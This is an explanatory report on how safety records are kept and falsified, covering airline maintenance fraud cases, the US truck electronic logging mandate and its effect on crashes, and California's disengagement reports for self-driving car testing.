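In July 1990 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced a 60-count indictment against Eastern Air Lines and nine of its managers, including a former vice president of maintenance. It was the first criminal case of its kind against an airline. The prosecutors alleged that between 1985 and 1989 managers had ordered staff to skip maintenance and falsify records to show that the work had been done. The neglected items included radar, landing gear and fuel systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Fliers Don’t Seem Worried by Indictment*. The US Attorney, Andrew Maloney, explained the motive by saying that "an airline only makes money with planes in the air" (Roanoke Times, 1990). None of the violations had caused an accident.

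Eastern's court-appointed trustee, Martin Shugrue, admitted irregularities in record-keeping at Kennedy airport in New York but denied a conspiracy. In December 1990 an affidavit alleged that supervisors had kept faking repairs until the previous month. Eastern replied that the accusers seemed to be striking mechanics and that the FAA had been watching the airline closely and had found nothing wrong (Los Angeles Times, *Eastern Faces New Allegations of Faking Data*, 1990). If the affidavit was right, the faking had continued while the FAA was watching closely.

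Eastern agreed to plead guilty to seven charges of falsifying records and pay $3.5 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 53 charges. The airline was already in liquidation, so the government stood to collect little or nothing. Cases against individuals continued, although the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern to Admit It Falsified Repair Data* had reported that nobody would be prosecuted under the agreement. In June 1994, 13 people were defendants in a 29-count indictment over the maintenance records in New York and Atlanta (U.S. District Court, E.D. New York, *U.S. v. Upton*, 1994). Prentice's *ValuJet Postscript* (1999) reports that Eastern's director of maintenance received a 27-month sentence.

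### SabreTech and ValuJet flight 592, 1996

The crash of ValuJet flight 592 began with the routine replacement of oxygen generators, the canisters that supply passengers' masks in an emergency. SabreTech, a repair company in Miami, was preparing three used airliners for ValuJet, and many of the planes' generators had passed their 12-year service life. Pulling a cord on a generator releases a spring-loaded hammer, which sets off a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and a great deal of heat.

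ValuJet's work cards told the mechanics how to remove the old generators and warned that unused ones could become extremely hot. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. SabreTech, Inc* (2001) recounts that a mechanic, John Taber, noticed that the shipping caps, which cover the firing pins, were missing. He asked his supervisor, who told him to put the generators aside and keep working. The mechanics wrapped the cords around the pins and taped them down. Prosecutors later alleged that technicians had nevertheless signed forms showing that they had fitted the caps.

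The records became less informative as the generators changed hands. The mechanics attached green tags that correctly read "unserviceable" and "out-of-date", but with no indication that the generators could still fire. Six weeks later a shipping clerk packed them in five boxes and described them on the ticket as empty. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet staff loaded the boxes onto flight 592. A fire broke out soon after takeoff and the plane crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

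After the crash, investigators examined the work cards. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) blamed SabreTech for how it prepared, packed and labeled the generators, ValuJet for failing to supervise its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

In 1999 a grand jury indicted SabreTech and three employees on 24 counts, including conspiracy and false statements on maintenance records. The trial jury acquitted SabreTech of every charge concerning the records and convicted neither of the two employees who stood trial, Daniel Gonzalez and Eugene Florence. The third, Mario Valenzuela, had fled before trial. A juror told CBS News that the jury did not think the two men had done anything intentionally.

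The jury convicted SabreTech of eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous material and one of willfully failing to train its staff. The trial judge fined it $2 million and ordered about $9 million in restitution. In 2001 the appeals court vacated the eight reckless-transport convictions because the statute behind the regulations punished only willful violations. The court wrote that SabreTech's staff "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". It upheld the training conviction, ruled out restitution and sent the case back for a new sentence.

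### Alaska Airlines flight 261, 2000

On January 31, 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The NTSB's 2002 accident report traced the loss of control to a jackscrew, a long threaded rod in the tail that adjusts the angle of the horizontal stabilizer. The threads of the nut that travels along the rod had worn away because they had too little grease.

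Mechanics had signed for two relevant jobs. At the airline's Oakland base in September 1997, they measured the looseness between the screw and the nut at 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed, and the work card called for a new nut. A later shift repeated the measurement, recorded 0.033 inches, noted that five rechecks had given the same result, and released the plane with the old nut. The second reading may have been honest, since the NTSB found the measuring procedure unreliable and the airline had been using a homemade version of the tool.

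The other job was the last scheduled greasing of the screw, in September 1999. The mechanic who signed for it told investigators that it had taken about an hour, but the NTSB estimated that doing it properly took about four. The airline had also lengthened the interval between greasings, with the FAA's approval.

Prosecutors were already conducting a criminal investigation of the Oakland base when the plane crashed. John Liotine, a lead mechanic there, had told the authorities in 1998 that supervisors were approving records for work not done properly. Liotine had also called for the new nut in 1997. Prosecutors extended their inquiry to flight 261 after the crash and closed it in 2003 without charging anyone.

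### Who signs and who sets the schedule

In all three cases, investigators knew from a signature whom to question. This is the main advantage of a signed record over an unsigned one, and it solves the attribution problem as long as people sign only for their own work. But the signature identifies the last person to handle the job, who may have had little control over the time allowed or whether the parts were in stock. Taber, for example, pointed out that the caps were missing, and his supervisor told him to carry on.

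The rules also apply to supervisors and managers. The falsification rule covers anyone who causes a false entry, and Filler notes that the FAA can charge a supervisor who pressed a mechanic into improper work, even if the supervisor never touched the record. In the Eastern case, prosecutors concentrated on managers. Cases based on pressure are harder to prove because there is little written evidence. Filler warns executives that a raised voice on a conference call about a delayed flight may be enough to make a mechanic think management wants the job signed off regardless.

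Airlines also remain legally responsible for airworthiness when they hire a contractor. Prentice, a lawyer and certified mechanic, complained that prosecutors had nonetheless charged SabreTech and its technicians while ValuJet faced only civil penalties and action against its operating certificate. Schedule pressure was well documented in the allegations against Eastern, but it is a less certain explanation for the other two cases. Prosecutors said that SabreTech had rushed its repairs for profit, but the jury rejected most of their case. No court tested the allegations about Alaska's Oakland base.

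### How the problems came to light

Many people in aviation assume that false records surface through a crash or an informant, and seldom because an inspector reads them. The cases mostly bear this out:

| Case | What first drew attention | What the records contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Staff complaints and FAA investigations | The basis of the guilty plea |
| SabreTech | The crash | Who had signed the work cards |
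| Alaska, Oakland base | A lead mechanic | Evidence for an inquiry that ended without charges |
| Alaska, jackscrew | The crash | Two conflicting measurements |
| AeroBearings | Customer complaints | The incomplete descriptions |
| Corporate jet near Los Angeles | An anonymous call | The overdue inspections |
| Kirst | An accident | The false time since overhaul |

AeroBearings is the clearest example. An FAA inspector spent three days at the company in December 2015 and found no discrepancies. Nine months later the FAA received two complaints, which came from customers, according to AVM Magazine. The agency's engine specialists looked at the company's repair data only after those complaints, and found it inadequate.

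Eastern is the main exception. Its pilots had sent the FAA more than 1,000 letters of complaint, Time reported, and a mechanic lost his job after going public. But FAA inspectors had also accused Eastern of keeping inadequate records in an earlier investigation, which ended in a $9.5 million penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Agrees to Pay Record Fine*. Filler lists record reviews, incidents and complaints as the three common ways falsification cases begin. In the reviews he describes, the FAA compared flight records or logbooks with invoices or pay records, which were independent or nearly independent traces that the law did not require anyone to keep.

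These seven episodes cannot establish how most false records are discovered, because crashes and contested revocations produce long public documents, while an airline that catches a false entry in its own audit may dismiss the mechanic without publicity. The number of false entries that were never discovered is also unknown. In these cases, inspectors reading maintenance records unprompted rarely started the investigation, but once they had a reason to look, they learned from the records where the work had gone wrong and who had signed for it.

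That makes informants and witnesses valuable, and criminal prosecution can discourage them from talking. Prentice noted that the SabreTech technicians were arrested partly because of statements they had given to accident investigators, who did not have to warn them of their rights. He expected other mechanics to demand immunity before they talked. The FAA was then trying to persuade airlines and their staff to report their own mistakes in return for protection from penalties, and Prentice thought operators would hesitate if the same information could later send someone to jail.

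## The electronic logging mandate and its effects on truck safety, 2012 to 2021

An inspector who reads a mechanic's entry or a trucker's paper log depends on the honesty of whoever wrote it. In 2012, Congress tried to reduce that dependence in trucking by ordering the use of electronic logging devices (ELDs). FMCSA issued the detailed rule in December 2015 and began applying it on December 18, 2017. The agency expected more accurate logs to reduce driver fatigue and crashes. Violations of the limits on working hours fell sharply within a year. But the main study found no decrease in crashes, and an increase in speeding and other unsafe driving, among the small companies the mandate affected most.

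### How the device makes a record

An electronic logging device connects to the engine control module, the computer that manages the engine, and reads whether the engine is on, whether the truck is moving, how far it has gone and how many hours the engine has run. The driver logs in at the start of the day, and the device automatically records driving time once the truck moves. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration exempted trucks older than model year 2000 and drivers who need to keep a log on no more than eight days in any 30.

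The device records the date, time, location, mileage, engine hours, and the identity of the driver, truck and company. It does this whenever the engine starts or stops or the driver changes status, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. Its clock must stay within ten minutes of standard time. If the truck stands still for five minutes, the device prompts the driver to enter a status. If the driver doesn't respond within a minute, the device records the driver as on duty but not driving.

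The driver in the earlier example had to get from Chicago to Dallas overnight and wrote a false 2 a.m. departure in a paper log. An ELD would show the truck leaving at noon and moving towards St. Louis hour by hour, so a second logbook would not help. The 11 hours of legal driving would run out at 11:30 p.m., shortly before Tulsa. The device would not stop the truck, so the driver could continue to Dallas, but the violation would be on record.

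The driver could also log out near Tulsa and keep driving. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the device then assigns the remaining 290 miles to an account labeled "Unidentified Driver". The next person to log in must either accept those miles or deny having driven them. The company must then assign them to the right driver or explain in writing why they remain unassigned, and keep the record for six months in case an inspector asks for it.

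An electronic logging device that works as the rule requires keeps a tamper-evident log. Every correction needs a note giving the reason, and the device keeps the original entry. In an example from FMCSA (2020), a driver logs a training session as off-duty time. The company asks to change it to on-duty time and explains why, but the entry doesn't change until the driver agrees. According to FMCSA's *What electronic logging device (ELD)-recorded data may not be edited?* (2022), driving time can move from the unidentified-driver account to a driver, or between two drivers who share a truck, but no edit may reduce the total. Nobody may edit the hourly entries, logins or engine starts.

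At a roadside inspection, the driver sends the log file to the officer. Some devices use a web service and email, while others use Bluetooth and a USB stick, but all produce the same standard set of data. Devices must also be able to show the data on a screen or print it, because the officer may have no signal. If the device breaks, the driver goes back to paper logs, and the company has eight days to repair it.

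### What the driver still supplies

The engine connection settles some questions and leaves others to the people involved.

| What the device measures | What people tell it |
|---|---|
| When the truck moved and how far | Who was driving |
| Where it was, to within about a mile | Whether the trip was work or personal use |
| How long it stood still | Whether the driver was working, off duty or asleep |

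An electronic logging device records driving time under whichever account is logged in. The company must check that each account matches a valid driver's license, but the engine signal cannot show who was at the wheel. A driver who logs in as a colleague creates an accurate record of the truck's movement under the wrong name, as European drivers did with borrowed tachograph cards.

Electronic logs make parked time no easier to verify than paper logs did. A driver who spends three hours loading and logs them as off duty saves three hours against the weekly limit. A driver who does paid work during ten hours logged as rest gains more, because the device then allows another 11 hours of driving even though the driver has not rested.

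Electronic logging devices record less detail when drivers use their trucks for personal trips. An off-duty driver going to a restaurant, for example, can select personal use on the device if the company allows it. The device then records location only to within about ten miles and leaves mileage and engine hours out of the hourly entries. This protects the privacy of people who live in their trucks, but it also gives an inspector less evidence if the trip was really a delivery.

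In terms of the deterrence model, the ELD made records of driving time harder to falsify and false ones easier to detect, but it did much less about false records of rest.

Under the rule, enforcement also came to depend on the companies that make the devices. A manufacturer registers on FMCSA's website and certifies that its product meets the specifications, and trucking companies must choose from the resulting list. FMCSA published a test procedure, but manufacturers could use any test they liked. The agency would run its own procedure only when investigating a device, and could remove the device from the list if the manufacturer did not fix the problems. Self-certification let the agency open the market without testing every product, but it left the accuracy of the logs to firms whose customers were the people being monitored. Fraudulent devices later exposed this weakness.

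### The forecast and the first federal study

FMCSA forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued these benefits at $572 million annually, less than a third of the rule's estimated cost of $1,836 million. The rule passed its cost-benefit test because FMCSA also expected it to save $2,438 million a year in paperwork, which exceeded the cost even without any safety benefit.

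The safety argument for recorders is that they make drivers obey the hours limits, which leaves drivers less tired and so less likely to crash. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit noted that FMCSA had no estimate of the safety benefits of recorders already in use. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute provided one in FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014).

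The researchers collected records for 2008 to 2012 from 11 trucking companies, covering 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. Six of the companies used electronic recorders for some of their drivers' logs. The researchers compared trucks with and without recorders, adjusting for the year, the company, other safety equipment and whether the truck did long-haul or regional work.

| Outcome per mile | Trucks with recorders compared with trucks without |
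|---|---|
| All crashes | 11.7% lower |
| Crashes the company judged preventable | 5.1% lower |
| Crashes serious enough for federal records | 1% lower, not statistically significant |
| Fatigue-related crashes | 1% lower, not statistically significant |
| Violations of the driving and duty limits | 53% lower |

The researchers concluded that recorders had a clear safety benefit and attributed the two results near zero to small samples. That explanation is reasonable for fatigue-related crashes, because there were only 987 and the data were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 22% increase. The researchers also lacked information on how long drivers had slept, so they probably missed some cases. The explanation is less convincing for serious crashes. There were nearly 9,000 of these, and the 95% confidence interval ran from an 8% reduction to a 6% increase, which makes a large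 benefit unlikely. The improvement must have been mostly in minor crashes, which companies recorded by different standards.

The results could also have been biased because the companies chose which trucks got recorders. One of the original 12 had tended to give them to new drivers, who might crash more often with or without a recorder, so the researchers dropped that company from the analysis. They thought it unlikely that other companies had done something similar, but could not rule it out because they had no data on individual drivers.

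The average also combines very different results from the six companies. Before any statistical adjustment, trucks with recorders had lower crash rates at three companies and higher rates at the other three. One company, whose recorder-equipped trucks crashed a third less often than its other trucks, accounted for more than half the miles driven with recorders.

Most of the companies in the study were large. The mandate would matter most to small companies that had not bought recorders voluntarily, and the study provided little evidence about them.

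### What happened after December 2017

The mandate allowed a better test because it imposed recorders on companies that had not chosen them. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, academics who study supply chains and economics, ran such a test by analyzing about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 1, 2017 to September 1, 2018. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarizes their paper, which appeared in the Journal of Operations Management.

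That period includes almost a year before the mandate. Enforcement was light from December 18, 2017 through the end of March 2018, and on April 1 FMCSA increased the penalties for driving without an ELD. The researchers compared small carriers (trucking companies) with eight large ones that had installed ELDs years earlier. The deadline changed little for the large carriers, so they show roughly what would have happened without it.

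The method estimates the mandate's effect by subtracting the change expected without it from the change observed. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own account in MHL News, gives figures for unsafe driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes improperly. Among single-truck carriers, officers recorded an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 in the same months of 2018, an increase of 43.4%. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, since traffic or policing could have changed for everyone. Among large carriers the increase was 6.5%. If the single-truck carriers had followed the same trend, they would have had about 264 violations a week, so the comparison attributes the other 92 to the mandate.

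This rough calculation from raw counts gives an increase of about 35%. The published paper, which controls for changes in freight volume, the number of small carriers and the number of inspections, gives an increase of 26%.

| Change from 2017 to 2018, before adjustment | One truck | Two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
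| Recordable crashes per week | +11.6% | Roughly similar to one truck | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Hours violations, by contrast, fell. Before the mandate, inspectors found a serious hours violation, such as a false log or driving too many hours, in 10.6% of inspections of single-truck carriers. The rate fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, a 43% drop overall. It then leveled off, which the researchers attribute to how rarely officers inspect any one truck. Large carriers had few such violations before the mandate, and their rate hardly changed.

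The fall in recorded driving-time violations is more likely due to drivers behaving better than to officers missing more violations, because ELDs make excess driving easier to detect. Some of the 6% who still broke the rules may have switched from falsifying driving time to falsifying rest, which the figures would not show.

The 11.6% increase in crashes for single-truck carriers is a raw comparison between two years, though press reports have sometimes presented it as the effect of the mandate. After adjusting for freight volume and the other factors, the researchers concluded that small carriers' crashes had not improved relative to large carriers' and might have gotten worse. This casts doubt on the forecast, at least in the first year, but does not establish that ELDs cause crashes.

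### Why drivers might have sped up

The researchers' explanation is that drivers who could no longer exceed their hours drove faster instead. An ELD limits the hours of drivers who are paid by the mile, but not their speed. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles a day by driving for 12 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour and falsifying the last hour. With an ELD, the driver has to stop after 11 hours, which at the same speed means 660 miles and the loss of 60 miles' pay. To cover 720 miles in that time, the driver would have to average about 65.5 miles an hour. Delays add to the pressure, because a driver who has lost five hours of the 14-hour window at a dock has a strong reason to hurry for the rest of the day.

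Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, reports Balthrop's view that drivers have every reason to hurry when the device on the dashboard shows that their time has nearly run out. FMCSA's rule did not require devices to warn drivers that a limit was near, but drivers who can see the remaining time can plan around it, including by speeding.

The best evidence for displacement is that unsafe driving increased most among the carriers the mandate affected most. The increase was largest for single-truck carriers, smaller for those with two to six trucks and smallest for those that already had ELDs. A general increase in speeding, or a general crackdown on it, would not obviously produce that order. Before anyone had data on a mandate, FMCSA's 2014 report on recorders also mentioned drivers' concern that the devices would encourage speeding.

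Whether displacement makes the roads more dangerous depends on how much harm each kind of violation does. The researchers cite evidence that unsafe driving is much more strongly linked to fatal truck crashes than fatigue is. If so, a modest increase in speeding could cancel out the safety benefit of much better compliance with the hours limits.

A later analysis also suggests that hours violations are a poor predictor of crashes. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) examined 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks between 2009 and 2022. Carriers that relied entirely on owner-operators, who own their trucks and lease them to the carrier, had 32% more hours violations than carriers that used only employee drivers, but about 5% fewer injury crashes. This does not show that breaking the hours rules is safe, because the owner-operators may have been more experienced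 or driven on safer roads, and the analysis could not account for either.

### What could undermine the result

The study covers less than nine months of the mandate, including only five months of strict enforcement. Drivers were still learning to use the devices, and companies might have needed more time to change their routes or stop serving customers with slow docks. Displacement could have faded as drivers and companies adapted.

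The choice of dates also matters more when the period is short. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report* quotes an early version of the research as finding 1,717 truck crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards. Light enforcement ran from December to March, when roads are icy, and the strict enforcement that followed covered spring and summer, so these figures don't by themselves show that ELDs increased crashes by 11% or that they slightly reduced them. Comparing the same months of 2017 and 2018 removes most of this problem, but the weather may still have been worse in one of the years.

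A bigger concern is that eight very large carriers may not show what tens of thousands of owner-operators would have done without a mandate. Large carriers are safer on average, but the National Academies found that differences in crash rates between carriers are mostly stable over time, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes a stable difference. The comparison fails if something other than the mandate affected small carriers more in 2018. For example, a busy freight market could have drawn owner-operators into longer trips or unfamiliar routes. The researchers controlled for total freight volume and the number of registered carriers, but those figures do not show how many miles each small carrier drove.

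The mix of drivers may also have changed. Owner-operators say the mandate pushed many experienced truckers out of the industry. If newcomers replaced them, violations and crashes could have increased even if no individual driver sped up. The mandate would still have caused the increase, but more flexible hours might not fix it.

A change in what officers looked for during inspections could also have affected the results, and controlling for the number of inspections does not capture it. An officer who no longer had to add up a paper log might have spent the time watching for speeding. This would explain an increase in unsafe-driving violations but not the lack of improvement in crashes, which do not depend on what officers choose to cite.

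Some critics argued that the researchers should have counted only fatigue-related crashes, which the mandate was supposed to prevent. Balthrop replied that such crashes are difficult to identify and are only part of the mandate's effect on safety. The critics are partly right, since the mandate could have reduced fatigue while increasing speeding, and the total would not show the first effect. But the total is the right figure for judging whether the mandate made the roads safer, because a crash caused by speeding hurts people as much as one caused by fatigue.

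Counting only crashes that were the trucker's fault would create another problem. FMCSA lets carriers submit evidence that a crash was not preventable, and disregards the crash in their safety scores if it agrees. In an earlier study, which Lockridge also describes, Scott and Balthrop found that single-truck carriers had disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks, which have staff to do the paperwork, had disputed 763 of 8,291. Excluding crashes ruled not preventable makes large carriers look safer than small ones but does not improve predictions of future crashes, so doing this when judging the mandate would have biased the comparison in favor of the large carriers in the control group.

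Later data support the finding on compliance. The National Academies reported that hours violations among the 1,365 carriers it studied had fallen substantially by 2022, partly because of the mandate. Its analysis compared carriers with each other and controlled for the mandate, the pandemic and other changes over time, so it did not test whether the mandate affected crashes.

### The argument over repeal

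When an early version of the study came out in January 2019, an FMCSA official said the agency had not seen it and could not comment on the crash or unsafe-driving results. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reported this response along with the agency's own figures, in which the share of driver inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018. The researchers' percentages are far higher, so the agency must use a different definition, but the trend is the same. The agency's figures do not address the researchers' main criticism, that better compliance had not led to fewer crashes. FreightWaves has since reported that the government cannot confirm whether the mandate improved safety.

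Supporters of electronic logs can point to benefits besides safety, such as the 20 minutes a day that drivers saved on paperwork in a study cited in FMCSA's 2014 report. On safety, the report cites a 2009 study in which Cantor and colleagues predicted 15.6% fewer crashes if every truck had a recorder. But they had no data on how far the trucks had traveled and could not tell which of the trucks that crashed had recorders, so their prediction is weaker evidence than a comparison made after the mandate.

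The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had fought the rule in court, asked Congress to abolish it. In the *Testimony of Lewie Pugh* (2020), the association's executive vice president told a Senate subcommittee that compliance had never been higher, yet crash rates were still getting worse. He said the mandate had cost about $2 billion with no proven safety benefit, and that small businesses bore too much of the burden. If Congress would not repeal it, he wanted an exemption for small carriers and drivers with good safety records.

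The study supports part of this case, because the cost of the devices is hard to justify on safety grounds if they do not prevent crashes among small carriers. But repeal would bring back logs that drivers could easily falsify, and investigators would lose a fairly reliable record of when a truck had moved. Another problem with the proposed exemption is that crashes are rare for any single truck, so even a careless owner-operator may go years without one. And a clean hours record on paper may only mean that the driver is good at falsifying it.

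Pugh also argued that the hours rules pushed drivers onto the road when they were tired or the weather was bad. Scott, Balthrop and Miller were more cautious about repeal but agreed that the rules needed more flexibility. Large carriers can often leave a trailer at a warehouse and drive away with another, while a small carrier has to wait for the customer to load or unload. In 2019 FMCSA proposed letting drivers pause the 14-hour window once a day for up to three hours, which would have reduced the incentive to make up lost time by speeding, but the window still runs during waits.

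Another possible response is to limit trucks' speed as well as drivers' hours. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* reports that the association's research foundation welcomed the finding but warned that safety advocates might use it to demand speed limiters, which cap a truck's speed. The association opposes them. Balthrop was also wary of them because motorists stuck behind two trucks that cannot exceed 62 miles an hour may take risks to pass.

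## Disengagement reports for self-driving cars, 2014 to 2026

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report each disengagement, which means roughly each time the software could not keep driving or a human had to take over. Disengagements are harder to define than the truck movements an electronic logging device records, which need no interpretation. The companies kept the underlying data and sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly summary, so in practice they decided what counted as a disengagement. Outsiders used the summaries to rank the companies, against the DMV's advice, and the DMV abolished the summaries in 2026.

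### What companies had to report

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver at the wheel, for testing with nobody at the wheel, and for deployment, which includes carrying paying passengers. The reporting rule, section 227.50, covered both kinds of testing but not deployment.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode under either of two conditions: the technology has detectably failed, or the car cannot operate safely unless the test driver takes control immediately. If the car has no driver, the second condition is that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires someone to deactivate the technology.

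Under this definition, a company had to report when a car lost track of its position and handed control back, or when a driver grabbed the wheel because the car was drifting towards a cyclist. It did not have to report when a driver took over to park for lunch.

Each report was due by January 1 and covered the 12 months to the end of November. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, and whether the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. The company also had to explain the cause in words a non-technical reader could understand. The report listed how many miles each car had driven itself on public roads each month, so anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

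Section 227.50 set no maximum disengagement rate, so even a thousand reported disengagements did not in themselves break a rule, whereas a trucker whose log showed 13 hours of driving had recorded a violation. Companies felt pressure to report a low number because of publicity.

### Where judgment came in

Suppose a car approaching a stopped delivery van hasn't braked by the time its test driver thinks it should, so the driver brakes. Whether safe operation required the takeover depends on what the car would have done next, which nobody saw. The company could accept the driver's view, or it could replay the scene in a simulator and leave the takeover out of its report if the simulated car stopped in time.

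Section 227.50 did not mention simulation, so it did not clearly allow or prohibit using one to exclude takeovers from the count. Counting every takeover by a nervous driver exaggerates the software's faults, but excluding some of them based on a simulation means relying on the company's own simulator, which the DMV could not check from the annual report.

The California DMV did not describe the rule consistently either. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the text of section 227.50. A company that followed the text would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the DMV's description, even if their cars had driven identically. Both companies would have reported truthfully under a definition they could defend.

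Companies also had some control over which miles counted. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists what the reports left out: private roads, other states, simulation, driving under deployment permits, and systems that need constant human supervision. The last exclusion matters for Tesla, whose driver-assistance software many people think of as self-driving. For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous trip in California and no disengagements, according to Claims Journal, so its disengagement rate of zero is almost no evidence of how well its cars drove.

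Leaving deployment out of the disengagement reports mattered more as the industry grew. Companies drove just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The disengagement reports left out any miles Waymo drove under its deployment permit.

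### One fleet, several rates

These choices can matter a lot. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles in a year, and its test drivers take control 100 times. Engineers review all the takeovers and sort them by cause and place.

| Reason for the takeover | San Francisco streets (20,000 miles) | California freeways (40,000 miles) | Arizona (40,000 miles) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software detected a failure | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
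| The car was doing something dangerous | 18 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| The driver was uneasy, but in simulation the car copes | 14 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Routine, such as the end of a shift | 8 | 8 | 9 | 25 |
| All takeovers | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

The simplest rate is 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles, or 1 per 1,000 miles. But the company has to report only its California driving, and it can choose among several ways of counting.

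| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover in California | 70 ÷ 60,000 | 1.17 |
| The same, without routine takeovers | 54 ÷ 60,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, also without those that simulation excuses | 36 ÷ 60,000 | 0.60 |

The company can also change its reported rate by moving some of its testing out of California. If it keeps the narrowest count but moves its city testing to another state, its California report covers only freeway driving, with 8 disengagements in 40,000 miles, or 0.20 per 1,000 miles. If it moves the freeway testing instead and keeps the cars in San Francisco, it reports 28 disengagements in 20,000 miles, or 1.40 per 1,000 miles. The second rate is seven times the first, although the software is the same.

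A company might have good reasons for any of these choices. Routine takeovers are weak evidence about safety, and Arizona may be a sensible place to test a car that will carry passengers there. The choice is definitional gaming if the company makes it to improve the figure, but an outsider who sees only the figure can't tell why the company made it.

### The published rates

For 2019, Claims Journal reported that Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and those of Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, averaged 12,221. That is 0.076 and 0.082 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Zoox, a startup, had about 0.6 per 1,000 miles. Aurora, whose chief executive had led Google's self-driving team, had 10.6, nearly 140 times Waymo's rate.

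Aurora drove only 13,429 miles autonomously on California roads that year and did much of its testing in simulation, so its disengagement rate doesn't show that its cars were 140 times as likely to do something dangerous. Even the small difference between Waymo and Cruise is hard to interpret, because Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco while Waymo also tested in quieter suburbs.

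Apple's figures changed the most. Apple averaged about one mile per disengagement in 2018 and about 118 in 2019, when it also drove far fewer miles. Better software, easier routes or counting fewer kinds of disengagement could each have contributed to the increase, and the published rates do not show how much each did.

The evidence that companies tested under different conditions is stronger than the evidence that they did so to improve their figures. Claims Journal reported that Arizona and Florida had become centers for testing partly because neither state required disclosure. This suggests that some companies preferred to test where they did not have to publish results, but it does not show that any company moved its hardest routes there to improve its California rate. The rule also left room for companies to use simulation to excuse takeovers, but showing that a particular company did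 so requires evidence about that company.

### What researchers found in the reports

Most researchers who analyzed the reports wanted to learn why self-driving cars fail, but they learned at least as much about how companies write the reports. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the 2023 reports of 21 companies, which listed 6,584 disengagements. Companies were required to give the facts behind each disengagement, but the reports contained only 312 different descriptions, about one for every 21 disengagements, because most companies wrote from templates.

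One disengagement report describes a driver who took over because the car was too close to the edge of its lane. The report gives the cause as an "object, lane detection or other issue" and adds that the roads were dry. That arguably satisfies a requirement for plain language, but an engineer could not use it to work out what went wrong. According to Ward, researchers who tried to turn the reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios found that the descriptions were repetitive and that many lacked the detail needed to reconstruct the event.

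Ward used software to sort the descriptions into eight groups by their wording. More than half of the disengagements fell into one group, in which the car had departed from the safe behavior its driver expected. In that group, 1,926 disengagements happened because the car wrongly predicted what would happen and then planned a poor maneuver. The analysis counts a template every time a company used it, so the result also depends on which companies reported the most disengagements and how they phrased them, though prediction may well have been the cars' main weakness.

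Earlier studies that Ward summarizes found that test drivers started 80% of the disengagements in the reports up to 2020, because they were uncomfortable with what the car was doing or did not trust it enough to wait. Most reported disengagements therefore came from human judgment rather than from the software detecting its own failure. This also shows that at least some companies reported precautionary takeovers, which a narrow reading of section 227.50 would have let them leave out. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier analyses that found large differences between companies in reporting practices and driving conditions.

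A study of the reports up to November 2018 found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, although Claims Journal reported that human intervention was typically less frequent on highways. Both could be true if the companies with the best software did most of the city driving. The combined data could then show a lower disengagement rate on city streets, even if every company's cars disengaged more often there than on freeways.

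The evidence linking disengagements to accidents is weak. One study of the reports up to January 2017 counted one accident for every 178 disengagements. Most disengagements therefore ended safely, but the ratio doesn't show that companies with fewer disengagements have fewer accidents. It also depends on what counts as a disengagement. If companies had reported half as many, the same accidents would have given a ratio of one in 89, and disengagements would have looked twice as dangerous.

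Another early study found a strong correlation between miles driven autonomously and accidents. This correlation would appear even if the cars' safety never changed, because more driving brings more opportunities to crash. It is also unclear whether more disengagements should mean more crashes or fewer. A driver who takes over early may prevent a crash, so a cautious test program could have many disengagements and few crashes.

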